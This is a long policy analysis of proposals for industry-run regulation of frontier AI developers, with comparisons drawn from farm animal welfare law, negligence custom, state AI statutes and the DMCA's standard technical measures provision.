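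The Treasury-backed plan is the vaguest of the three. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what tests the regulator would use, how it would be funded or what the SEC would do.

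| Plan | What makes developers join | What makes the body write standards | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A statute | Requests with a deadline, then the agency's own rule | An antitrust exception; he proposes no liability shield |
| Google | Having a frontier model | Nothing specified beyond federal oversight; no deadline | Possible automatic approval abroad; nothing on liability or antitrust |
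| Hassabis | Nothing at first; later, access to the American market | Nothing specified; he suggests quarterly updates | Prestige; nothing on liability or antitrust |
| Treasury-backed | Not reported | Not reported | More predictable treatment than in June; no legal protection reported |

None of these plans offers the safe harbour that Ball wants. They rely instead on market access and the threat of something worse, and Thomas wrote in April that the body would strengthen the liability system, which copes badly with catastrophes. An antitrust exception could still help developers. Hassabis wants his body to be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry, but competitors who agree to slow down together run the legal risk that Felstead describes, which Hassabis doesn't mention.

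Google's hope of approval abroad depends on other governments. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept the verdict of a body that American companies pay for. If they are right, members would get less from Google's plan than it promises.

### From a binding body to a voluntary accord

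Officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Trump and to developers including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August. Trump then telephoned Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who objected to it, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which retells a Politico report. One person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would endanger America's lead over China, and Hassabis's review could take about that long.

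By early September the White House was weighing two options, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that officials were by then debating only how much self-regulation to have.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which set up a weaker arrangement than a FINRA-style body. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The signatories also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices," and accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House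 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The accord has the same weakness as Hassabis's first phase, but it doesn't promise a second phase as he does. No agency can demand a standard from the signatories or write one if they fail to agree, and signing a voluntary accord doesn't exempt their meetings from antitrust law.

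It isn't clear whether the administration has given up the stronger plan. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas people had floated. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released a much stricter rival framework in October, under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate. She had not introduced it as a bill when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) described it in late November. If developers thought something like it could pass, they might find a supervised industry body more attractive, as Covino predicted.

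### Who would control the body

The most common objection is capture, meaning that the companies would end up controlling the body meant to control them. FINRA's record gives critics some support. In discussing FINRA's conflicts of interest, Fortune (2026) notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC supervising it.

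Thomas replies that the SEC has compared such bodies with other arrangements and consistently found them worth keeping. But the SEC helps to run this system, so it is not a neutral judge. His stronger argument is that scandals have led to reforms. After a 1994 scandal over how dealers quoted share prices, the SEC required more diverse boards with seats for the public, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff's fraud. However, these reforms came after investors had lost money, and developers of frontier AI may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

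Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling debt paid the agencies that rated it. They also worry that a board's public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so that its public majority becomes nominal. They would therefore separate defining what "safe" means from building test equipment and running tests. AI companies could pay for shared equipment but not for the work of defining "safe".

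Thomas's charge on computing power wouldn't satisfy them, because Google, for one, both sells computing power and develops frontier models. But it does address the most important part of the problem, because a company can't withhold a compulsory charge after a bad test result, whereas a credit-rating agency that offended a client could lose its business. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, similarly asks for funding that is required by law and independently administered. He also wants a public-interest majority on the board, published summaries of audits and limits on how freely staff can move between the body and the companies.

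Thomas replies more broadly that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a body with public procedures would at least make their influence visible. Trump's call with Zuckerberg suggests that companies would keep lobbying privately while also working through the body. Zuckerberg used the call to lobby the president over appointments to a regulator that didn't yet exist. The supervising agency's veto over governors would give companies more appointments to lobby about.

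### Where AI differs from stockbroking

FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with unusual political influence and able to coordinate votes easily with the others. Thomas accepts that having so few members concentrates power, and asks for strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a small membership would make oversight easier, because officials could watch every frontier developer closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

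Thomas is less worried that large companies will write rules to keep out small ones, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This answers the complaint about expense, but it doesn't help a newcomer whose product a rule forbids outright. Thomas also relies on public comment, which would let the newcomer object to the rule but not vote on it.

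FINRA also does a different job. It supervises how brokers behave and seldom examines financial products before they are sold, whereas most of these plans would have the AI body test models before release. The AI body would need reliable tests, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and that models change after testing. It would also need to keep its files secret, because they would describe dangerous abilities in unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make the body a prime target for foreign spies.

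Ramzanali and Lenhart make the more basic objection that an AI body would lack FINRA's legal foundation. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, as well as its own rules, and it works under an agency with nearly a century of securities law behind it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise accepts that such a body could be part of AI regulation but not the whole. This is a good reason to pass ARI's duties alongside creating an industry body. If the statute said clearly how safe a model had to be, weak rules written by members could do less harm, and the agency could more easily show that a rule was inadequate.

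Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator all the advantages of an industry body, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He doesn't expect it to, because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year but has repeatedly approved private bodies that can pay what they like. His case for an industry body over a government one therefore rests partly on a guess about what Congress will accept.

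### How much power Congress can give a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private organisation unsupervised power to coerce people. A private body may help to regulate if public officials keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided, at an early stage of *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*.

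An AI body that refused to pass a model might cause a similar dispute. A model can lose much of its value in a few months' delay, so the developer could argue that an appeal to the agency would come too late. Thomas's design is fairly well suited to handling this, because the agency approves the rules, hears appeals and handles the heaviest penalties. But he doesn't say whether a developer could release a model while appealing a failed test.

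The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would stay private for long. After 1934, stock exchanges had wide freedom to govern themselves, with the government ready to step in, but Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over them in 1975. Cato thinks the same would happen to an AI body, because courts would demand more government control as the body became more powerful, and each new approval or appeal would slow it down. Developers would then face much of the delay that the body was supposed to spare them.

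Cato's alternative is a set of smaller private bodies, each with one subject and its own federal supervisor. One for cybersecurity could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them and decide which models they covered. The private bodies would write and run tests, but an agency would either make any decision to block a model or fine a developer, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

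Cato Institute staff recognise that developers might look for the most lenient body, as they might under Ball's scheme. A general-purpose model can pose several kinds of risk, so its developer would also have to deal with several bodies. Cato doesn't name a supervisor for the risk that developers lose control of a model, and no existing agency obviously fits.

The constitutional limits partly help people who want strict standards. Thomas notes that some courts seem to require a supervising agency to have the power to edit a private body's rules, and an agency with that power doesn't have to accept a weak draft. Google compares the FARO to bodies subject to a government veto, so its plan might need a stronger supervisor than Google describes to survive a court challenge.

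The Washington Examiner's opinion piece also suggests letting any compulsory body expire after five years unless it has improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers. This would give members that value the body a reason to keep its rules good enough for Congress to renew it, though members that would rather have no rules could wait for it to expire.

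## Does exempting customary practice stop firms agreeing to stricter standards?

Safe harbours, government duties and industry bodies all work better if firms prefer a good standard to none. A firm may be content without one if the law already excuses it for doing what its competitors do. Under the participation condition, such a firm has a reason to agree to a standard only if it faces the threat of a new rule or pressure from customers. If that is right, an exempt industry should write undemanding standards while regulation looks unlikely, and accept stricter ones when a threat becomes credible. American farming is a good test because many states have exempted it for decades.

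### Farming exemptions and the industry's own guidelines

Every US state bans cruelty to animals, but the Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms* lists 37 that exempt common or recognised farming practices unless a law specifically prohibits them. The institute campaigns for stricter laws, but it cites each state's statute. A farmer in one of these states can castrate a piglet without anaesthetic, while someone who did the same to a dog could be prosecuted.

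Many of the exemptions date from the 1980s and 1990s. In his 1996 article *Beyond the Law*, the lawyer David Wolfson counted 28 states with such exemptions. Seventeen states had added one in the previous ten years. Wolfson inferred that some standard farming methods might have been illegal before, since otherwise farmers would not have needed the change. That is plausible, though a legislature might also pass an exemption to reassure farmers who were in little danger of prosecution.

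No federal law specifically governs how farmers treat animals on the farm, so trade associations have written their own guidelines. Jones and Pawlinger (2017), both of the Animal Welfare Institute, describe these in *Voluntary Standards and Their Impact on National Laws and International Initiatives*. United Egg Producers, whose members produce about 95% of American eggs, allowed farmers to give each caged hen as little as 67 square inches, less than three-quarters of a sheet of letter paper. The National Pork Board's guidelines required enough room for pigs to lie down and stand up but gave no measurement.

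Enforcement was mostly weak too. The chicken and turkey associations recommended outside audits but did not penalise producers that failed them. United Egg Producers was stricter. It let a farm print its logo on cartons only if the farm passed a yearly audit and filed quarterly reports. That gave farms a commercial reason to comply, even though they had no liability to avoid.

An exemption therefore doesn't stop an industry from writing standards. Jones and Pawlinger think the associations wrote theirs mainly to prevent government intervention and reassure consumers, and undemanding standards were enough for both.

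Canada got a stricter result from a voluntary process. Its National Farm Animal Care Council includes animal welfare groups as well as farmers, and the federal government helps pay for its codes. Four provinces refer to these codes in their animal protection laws, so inspectors can cite them in court as a description of acceptable practice. In 2014 the council's pig code prohibited new or rebuilt barns from using gestation crates, in which a pregnant sow can't turn around. Jones and Pawlinger doubt that the council would have done this if large pork producers had not already promised to give up the crates. Even so, the difference between the two countries' guidelines may be due as much to who helped write them as to how the law treats custom.

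### What made farmers change

Michigan is the clearest case of an exempt industry agreeing to a stricter rule. The state had exempted customary farming practices shortly before Wolfson wrote in 1996. In 2009 the industry backed two bills, one to write its own quality-assurance programmes into law and another to set up an advisory board that it would dominate. Animal welfare groups wanted stricter rules and could try to put them to a state ballot. To avoid that, the industry accepted a law restricting cages and crates. The law required 144 square inches per hen, more than twice the minimum in the egg producers' guidelines.

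The industry had no more liability in 2009 than before, but it faced a higher chance of a rule it would like even less. Its agreement therefore fits the participation condition well. The law gave egg farmers ten years to comply, and in 2019, as the deadline approached, a bill would have repealed the restrictions. Legislators instead gave them until the end of 2024 and required cage-free housing. A long phase-in can make an industry more willing to agree, but it also gives opponents time to undo the agreement.

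Elsewhere, voters imposed the rules by ballot. Florida's voters restricted gestation crates in 2002, and those in Arizona, California and Massachusetts later passed similar measures with 62% to 78% of the vote. These laws directly cover few animals because most pigs and hens live in other states. Ufer (2022), in *State Policies for Farm Animal Welfare in Production Practices*, estimated for the US Department of Agriculture that bans on gestation crates would cover just over 7% of the country's breeding sows by 2026.

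Bans on sales reach much further. Ufer expected laws against selling eggs from hens in illegal cages to apply to nearly a quarter of the American population by 2026. An Iowa egg farmer accused of cruelty can rely on the state's exemption, but it doesn't help him sell eggs in California.

Large buyers also changed practice, sometimes faster than legislators did. After McDonald's, Wendy's and Burger King began auditing their suppliers' slaughterhouses, the proportion that stunned animals properly at least 95% of the time rose from three in ten to nine in ten. In 2007 two leading veal producers promised to stop using crates within ten years, and their trade association then urged its other members to do the same. But some companies' policies were very weak. Kroger, the largest American grocery chain, only encouraged its suppliers to give up gestation crates.

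The results are easiest to see in egg farming. Ufer reports that 24% of American laying hens were in cage-free housing in 2021. By May 2026 the figure was about 48%, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. Caputo, Lusk and Tonsor (2023), whose work was supported by egg and food industry groups, attribute the longer-term rise to state regulation, retailers' pledges and consumer demand. These causes are hard to separate, since a retailer may pledge partly because it expects a law, and a legislator may find a law easier to pass once big retailers have pledged.

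The exemptions stayed in place throughout this period, so they didn't stop the industry from changing, but they may have slowed it down. Ufer counts 14 states that passed laws on farm practices between 2002 and 2022. States without an exemption for customary practice were more likely to pass them (five of 13, or 38%) than states with one (nine of 37, or 24%).

That is weak evidence that exemptions matter. If two fewer of the 13 states had acted, the difference would have disappeared. A powerful farm lobby could also explain the difference, since it could win an exemption in one decade and block a cage law in the next. Farmers in states without an exemption may still face little liability, because prosecutors often give cruelty cases low priority and evidence is hard to collect without an undercover investigator or a whistleblower. Repealing an exemption would do little for a state's animals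 unless someone enforced the cruelty law.

### New Jersey's "routine husbandry practices"

New Jersey's legislature tried to hold farmers to a higher standard than customary practice. In January 1996 it gave the state's Department of Agriculture six months to write standards for the "humane raising, keeping, care, treatment, marketing, and sale" of livestock. Farmers who followed the standards would be presumed not to be cruel to their animals. The governor vetoed the $50,000 the bill set aside for the work, and the department didn't publish a draft until 2003.

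The draft permitted "routine husbandry practices", meaning techniques that farmers commonly used and accepted as necessary or beneficial. Critics objected that a practice could be common without being humane. The department then narrowed the definition to techniques "commonly taught by veterinary schools, land grant colleges, and agricultural extension agents". (Land-grant colleges receive federal support under laws from 1862 and 1890, and extension agents advise farmers.) Bernard Rollin, an animal welfare expert, told the court that this was hardly an improvement, because such schools often taught what was productive rather than what was humane.

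A coalition of animal protection groups, including the Animal Welfare Institute, challenged the rules. An appeals court upheld all of them, but in July 2008 the state's supreme court unanimously struck down the exemption for routine practices. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *New Jersey SPCA v. New Jersey Department of Agriculture* (2008) reproduces the opinion, in which the court gives two reasons for striking down the exemption.

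The first was the wording of the statute. Pennsylvania had exempted "normal" farming and Colorado had exempted "accepted" practices, but New Jersey's legislature had chosen the word "humane". The department couldn't comply with the statute by treating every routine practice as humane.

The court also held that the department had handed its decision to others without permission. It had accepted whatever any veterinary school, agricultural college or extension agent taught, apparently anywhere in the world, and had tried to collect their curricula only once the case was before the supreme court. The judges would probably have let the department rely on Rutgers, the state university, and perhaps on a veterinary school in New York or Pennsylvania, if it had examined what they taught. On this reasoning, a regulator may borrow an outside standard but must first check that the standard does what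 the legislature asked.

The department also lost on some specific practices. The court found no support for letting farmers dock the tails of dairy cows, which American and Canadian veterinary associations opposed and even the industry's trade group discouraged. It accepted that farmers could castrate livestock, trim birds' beaks and trim turkeys' toes humanely. But the rules protected anyone "knowledgeable" who did these things in a way that would "minimize pain", and the department had defined neither term. The judges found this circular, because the rules treated a practice as humane whenever a suitable person performed it, without saying who was suitable.

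The court let the department permit crates for pigs and calves, because the scientific evidence supported both sides and the choice fell within the department's expertise. It also stressed that its ruling did not ban any practice. Farmers could continue any practice that had lost its automatic protection, but an enforcement agency could now try to prove that it was cruel. Farmers' expected liability therefore rose from zero, though probably not by much.

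The department later rewrote the rules. Only a veterinarian may now dock a cow's tail, and only for an individual animal. Anyone trimming beaks must meet a definition of "knowledgeable" and follow the guidelines of United Egg Producers. The regulator adopted a written standard once it could no longer rely on custom. But United Egg Producers had published guidelines before the ruling, so the case is not evidence that removing an exemption leads an industry to write a standard. A rule that relies on the industry's own guidelines may also require little more than custom did.

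Farmers seemed to value written rules as protection against enforcement they couldn't predict. At their annual convention in 2010, delegates urged the state's farmers to keep following the standards, which they described as "largely upheld". The background note to their resolution said that animal cruelty societies were ignoring the rules and using "individual and arbitrary standards" in their investigations (New Jersey Department of Agriculture, *Humane Treatment of Livestock*, 2010). This complaint is similar to Ball's about juries, and suggests that an industry becomes more interested in an agreed standard when somebody might hold it to a different one.

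### How courts treat custom in negligence cases

In most American injury cases, following custom is only evidence of care. The classic decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

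Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Hand also noted that some tugs did carry radios, so he was not rejecting a uniform practice. Still, after the decision a tug owner risked liability by waiting for every competitor to buy a radio first. Trade associations also had more reason to agree on proper equipment, because a reasoned written standard might persuade a judge when habit alone would not.

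Doctors had much stronger protection. For most of the twentieth century, courts judged a doctor by what other doctors ordinarily did, and a jury could not usually find the whole profession careless. In the famous exception, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although specialists didn't routinely test people under 40. Many state courts have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, but custom still counts for more in medicine than in most other fields.

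Medical societies have published many clinical guidelines, even though doctors are protected when they follow customary practice. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that protecting custom stops people from writing standards. But doctors differ from most firms because they have professional reasons to agree on good treatment, and those who write guidelines seldom have to pay for what they recommend.

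The best empirical work examines whether doctors follow a legal benchmark, not whether they write stricter ones. American courts once compared a doctor only with others in the same area, but over several decades most states switched to a national comparison. In a 2013 study in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Michael Frakes found that when a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its doctors' use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. He found no accompanying change in patients' health.

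In a second study in 2016, Frakes and Anupam Jena, who is a doctor and economist, looked at quality of care. They found signs that treatment improved where the change in law held doctors to a higher standard, but no evidence that it got worse where the new standard was arguably lower.

Both legal rules in these studies judged doctors against customary practice, and they differed only in which doctors' practice was the benchmark. The studies are good evidence that a customary benchmark can raise the standard of the worst performers. They don't test whether the whole profession would have improved faster if courts had treated doctors like tug owners, and neither study measured how strict the profession's guidelines became.

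### What California and New York require of AI developers

No American state exempts AI developers from liability merely for following custom. But California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, refers to custom when it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". They must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same description. California's statute doesn't define a best practice or specify how many developers must agree to make a consensus.

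SB 53 imposes a duty to disclose, which works quite differently from a farming exemption. Suppose every leading developer skips a particular test for dangerous capabilities, and a model that would have failed it helps someone carry out an attack. Under a rule like the one for farms, a developer could end the case by proving that skipping the test was customary. SB 53 provides no such defence. Even if the developer complied fully with the statute by describing what it does, a court could still decide, as Hand did, that the whole industry had been careless.

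Disclosure by one developer may even increase its rivals' liability. If one company's framework describes a cheap and effective safeguard, an injured person can ask why a rival didn't use it, and the rival could not easily claim that it had never heard of it.

SB 53 does little to encourage developers to agree on new practices, though. Once the industry agrees on a practice, every large developer has to explain publicly how it approaches that practice, even if it would rather not adopt it. This gives reluctant companies a reason to keep the consensus vague, but the effect is probably small.

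Industry custom can also limit what laws require, even when they contain no exemption for it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compares state bills on frontier AI with international rules and companies' voluntary commitments. It finds that modest bills that match existing industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

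Something similar happened with outside evaluation. The first version of the RAISE Act required it, and legislators added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final text includes one. Developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois does require audits, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported that requirement. Legislators can go a little beyond current practice when leading firms agree, so firms that are content with current practice have considerable influence over the law even without an exemption.

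### Whether developers can lower the benchmark

A standard that refers to current practice can weaken when that practice weakens. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing risks from more capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

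Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, so the rewrite gave outsiders more information even as it weakened the promise to stop.

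Before the rewrite, an official or an injured person could point to a leading developer that had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. That was harder to do afterwards. It is less clear that the change lowered an industry-consensus best practice, because one company's promise was never a consensus, though the change may have prevented a consensus from forming.

The rewrite had little direct legal effect. California's SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with that law. Anthropic had no exemption, so an exemption did not cause the change. The company attributed it to competition, the problem that Thomas wants to solve by making membership of an industry body compulsory. The case does show that custom would be an unreliable condition for legal protection,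 because even the most careful firm can have good commercial reasons to become less careful.

Custom is especially easy to change in an industry with so few firms. Suppose five developers test their models for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days before release, and a court treats the middle figure, 30, as customary. If the developer that tests for 50 days cuts this to 15, the middle figure drops to 20, which lowers the benchmark for everyone by a third. By contrast, the Iowa Egg Council counts 627 American egg businesses with at least 50,000 hens, and none of them alone could have much effect on what is customary.

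This can happen without developers conspiring, because each can respond to its competitors, and each change makes the next one easier to defend. Judging everyone by the most careful company would not fully solve the problem, because that company can change its policy too. A fixed written standard would solve it, at least until someone revised the standard. ARI's proposal that a regulator's minimum standards should never let the margin of safety fall would also solve it, though officials would need a way to drop safeguards that proved useless.

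### When writing custom into law brings firms up

The opposite argument is that most of the danger comes from firms that don't even follow customary practice. Twenty AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but nobody could fine a company that ignored them. SB 53 made several of the same measures compulsory for large developers, including publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and reducing them. Developers that already did all this had to change little, but any that had published nothing had to start publishing. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that firms that fall short of customary practice may improve without the others getting worse.

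Firms may also agree more readily to a law that requires only what most of them already do. The leading developers have little to lose, and they gain if a careless rival has to spend as much on safety as they do. A legislature that insisted on a much stricter law might end up with none, as California did in 2024.

Arizona's egg rules show both the benefit and the danger. In 2009 the state made the egg producers' 2008 guidelines compulsory for farms with at least 20,000 hens. It also required most eggs sold in the state to come from hens kept to that standard. Large farms outside the association's voluntary programme therefore had to meet the guidelines too. But the guidelines allowed 67 square inches for each hen, and the law that authorised the rules barred cities and counties from regulating poultry farming any further, so local governments could not require more than the industry's minimum.

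Later state laws used the same association's guidelines to set stricter requirements. Colorado and Utah both required larger farms to adopt cage-free housing by 2025 and referred to United Egg Producers' guidelines for the details. The association had guidelines for both caged and cage-free housing, and legislators chose the stricter ones. Both states exempt customary farming from their cruelty laws, but egg farmers could no longer rely on custom to avoid cage-free housing once it was compulsory.

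## Does legal protection bring firms to write a standard that does not yet exist?

Colorado and Utah could refer to cage-free guidelines because United Egg Producers had already written them. Where no standard exists, a legislature can offer firms legal protection and hope that they will write one. Congress tried versions of this in 1998 for online copyright and children's privacy. Several states have since protected companies that follow cybersecurity frameworks, but others had written those frameworks before the states passed their laws.

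The copyright law has produced no standard. Online services received their protection at once, and an agreed standard could only make that protection harder to keep.

### How section 512(i) works

When someone uploads a pirated song to a website, the copyright owner may want to sue the site as well as the uploader. Owners can claim damages without proving a financial loss, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts these at $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A site found liable for 1,000 songs could owe from $750,000 to $150 million.

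The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects services from having to pay for what their users copy. Section 512(i) of the copyright statute sets two conditions for every service that wants this protection. It must adopt and carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It must also accommodate, and not interfere with, "standard technical measures", meaning tools that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. As the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) explained in a letter to two senators, a tool qualifies only if:

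- copyright owners and service providers developed it by "broad consensus", in an open, fair and voluntary process involving more than one industry;
- anyone can obtain it on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms;
- it doesn't impose substantial costs on services or substantial burdens on their systems.

Congress expected quick results. Committee reports urged both sides to start talks without delay, and pointed to the copy protection that film and electronics companies had agreed for DVDs. But in a 2020 report on the safe harbours, the U.S. Copyright Office found that nobody had designated any technology as a standard technical measure. Most people who commented to the Office in 2022 still thought none qualified, and none seems to have appeared since.

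A service keeps its protection without a standard for the following reasons:

1. The law requires it to accommodate whatever standard technical measures exist.
2. None exists, so the service meets this condition by doing nothing.
3. If the two sides agreed on a measure, every service that wanted protection would have to accommodate it, including those that had opposed it.
4. A service that failed to do so could lose its protection and face damages for its users' copying.
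5. No measure can qualify without a broad consensus that includes service providers, so they can prevent all this by not agreeing.

Suppose a service would expect to pay 100 in damages without protection (the figures are invented). Accommodating a new measure costs 5 and carries a 4% risk of getting something wrong and losing the protection. Agreeing therefore has an expected cost of 9 (5 plus 4% of 100), and refusing costs nothing. In the participation condition, U is already zero and so is p, because no official can impose a measure if the talks fail.

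If Congress had withheld protection until the two sides agreed, refusing would have cost the service 100, and it would have accepted a measure costing up to 96. But copyright owners could then have rejected every proposal, leaving services exposed to lawsuits until the services gave in. A deadlock would have benefited the owners instead of the services, so Congress would also have needed someone to break it.

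The Copyright Alliance (2022), which represents copyright owners, says that services stay out of work on new measures and can then claim that any result lacks broad consensus. The Alliance has an interest in blaming the services. The Copyright Office was more cautious, but accepted that section 512(i) "may inadvertently discourage" services from cooperating.

The repeat-infringer condition suggests that the legal protection was valuable enough to matter. Cox Communications, an internet provider, lost its protection because it had no reasonable policy for cutting off customers who kept downloading pirated music. A jury then ordered it to pay $1 billion, although the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in March 2026. Both conditions offer the same protection to the same companies, but courts could enforce the one about repeat infringers because each service has to meet it on its own and can't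 stop it from applying.

### The services' own explanation

Services and their allies say the idea was impractical from the start. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the Copyright Office that a standard measure would amount to a technology mandate for many thousands of different platforms. Google said one requirement for all of them would be unworkable, especially for small services. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, defends the consensus rule and thinks no measure has won enough support "for good reasons".

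Some people on the other side partly agree. At a 2016 hearing, Dean Marks of the Motion Picture Association suggested that the variety of platforms and the speed of change had made it harder to agree on a standard. He pointed out that peer-to-peer file sharing didn't exist when Congress passed the law. His employer would have gained from a standard, so his view is better evidence than the same claim from Google.

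Errors are another concern. Automated tools can't reliably recognise fair use, which lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. In the U.S. Copyright Office's (2022) separate consultations on tools that services use voluntarily, the creator Josh Pierce said a mistaken match on YouTube could send weeks of his income from a video to the company that had flagged it. The Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit that hosts fan fiction, said it almost certainly couldn't afford technology to tell infringing works from legitimate ones, even if someone could build it.

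But much of the technology did exist. Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch and Vimeo all use audio fingerprinting, which compares an upload with a database of known recordings. Large services were willing to pay for such tools when they could choose the terms. A standard measure would have to be available to everyone, whereas under private agreements the services can decide who has access, and many individual artists complain that they have none.

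Some large copyright owners also had mixed feelings about a common standard. The Motion Picture Association supported giving the government the power to designate measures, but warned that a designated measure could become a "lowest common denominator". Its members' existing agreements with services already did more than any standard was likely to require.

Web crawlers help separate the two explanations. These programs search websites for copies of a work, and many services use them to index content. The Copyright Office's 2020 report could identify only one obstacle to crawlers becoming a standard measure, which was the lack of a group or forum that could officially vote on it. The services' incentives explain this better than cost and diversity do, because some sites block crawlers, and a site that blocked a standard measure would risk its protection.

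The lack of a forum also matters. Congress told two industries with opposing interests to agree, but it didn't say who should convene the talks, how many votes made a consensus or when they had to finish. Even services that wanted a standard would have had trouble knowing when one had been agreed.

The services' explanation convincingly explains why there is no single tool for the whole internet, but it is less convincing about why there are no measures for parts of it. The Copyright Office reads the law as allowing a measure for one kind of work, such as sound recordings, without the consent of every other industry. The incentive to refuse is therefore probably the larger cause of the lack of these narrower measures.

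### Proposals to break the deadlock

The two consultations the Copyright Office held in 2022 didn't bring the sides together. The one on standard measures drew 57 comments. The one on voluntary tools drew more than 6,000, and the Office followed it with two public meetings and six moderated discussions. Participants in these disagreed more than they agreed, for example on whether to expect less of small services. Medium-sized services are in a particularly difficult position because they may have more infringement than small ones but can't afford the tools the largest use.

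The Office recommended that Congress define "broad consensus" as substantial agreement, not unanimity, among the industries a measure directly affects. It also recommended letting the two sides designate a tool that one company had developed alone, and listing factors for deciding when a cost is substantial, such as how much infringement occurs on a service.

These changes would make it easier to recognise a measure that services wanted, but wouldn't give them a reason to want one. The Office noted that the consensus rule lets groups block a measure. It was open to replacing the loss of protection with a milder penalty or a reward, but it had no concrete proposal and nobody had offered one.

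It also rejected a stronger remedy. In 2020 it had suggested that Congress could give it authority to oversee the development of measures, but by 2022 it had decided that it lacked the money, staff and technical knowledge to designate them.

The U.S. Senate's *Strengthening Measures to Advance Rights Technologies Copyright Act of 2022* (2022), a bill from Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy, would have given government that job anyway. It would have worked as follows:

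1. Every three years, copyright owners, services and others could ask the Librarian of Congress to designate a technical measure. Nobody could propose a privately owned tool without its owner's agreement.
2. The head of the Copyright Office would hold a public hearing, examine costs, privacy, security and effects on free expression, and make a recommendation.
3. The Librarian could then designate the measure and say which services it covered.
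4. Those services would have at least a year to implement it, and could challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.
5. A copyright owner could sue a service that didn't make commercially reasonable efforts to accommodate the measure.

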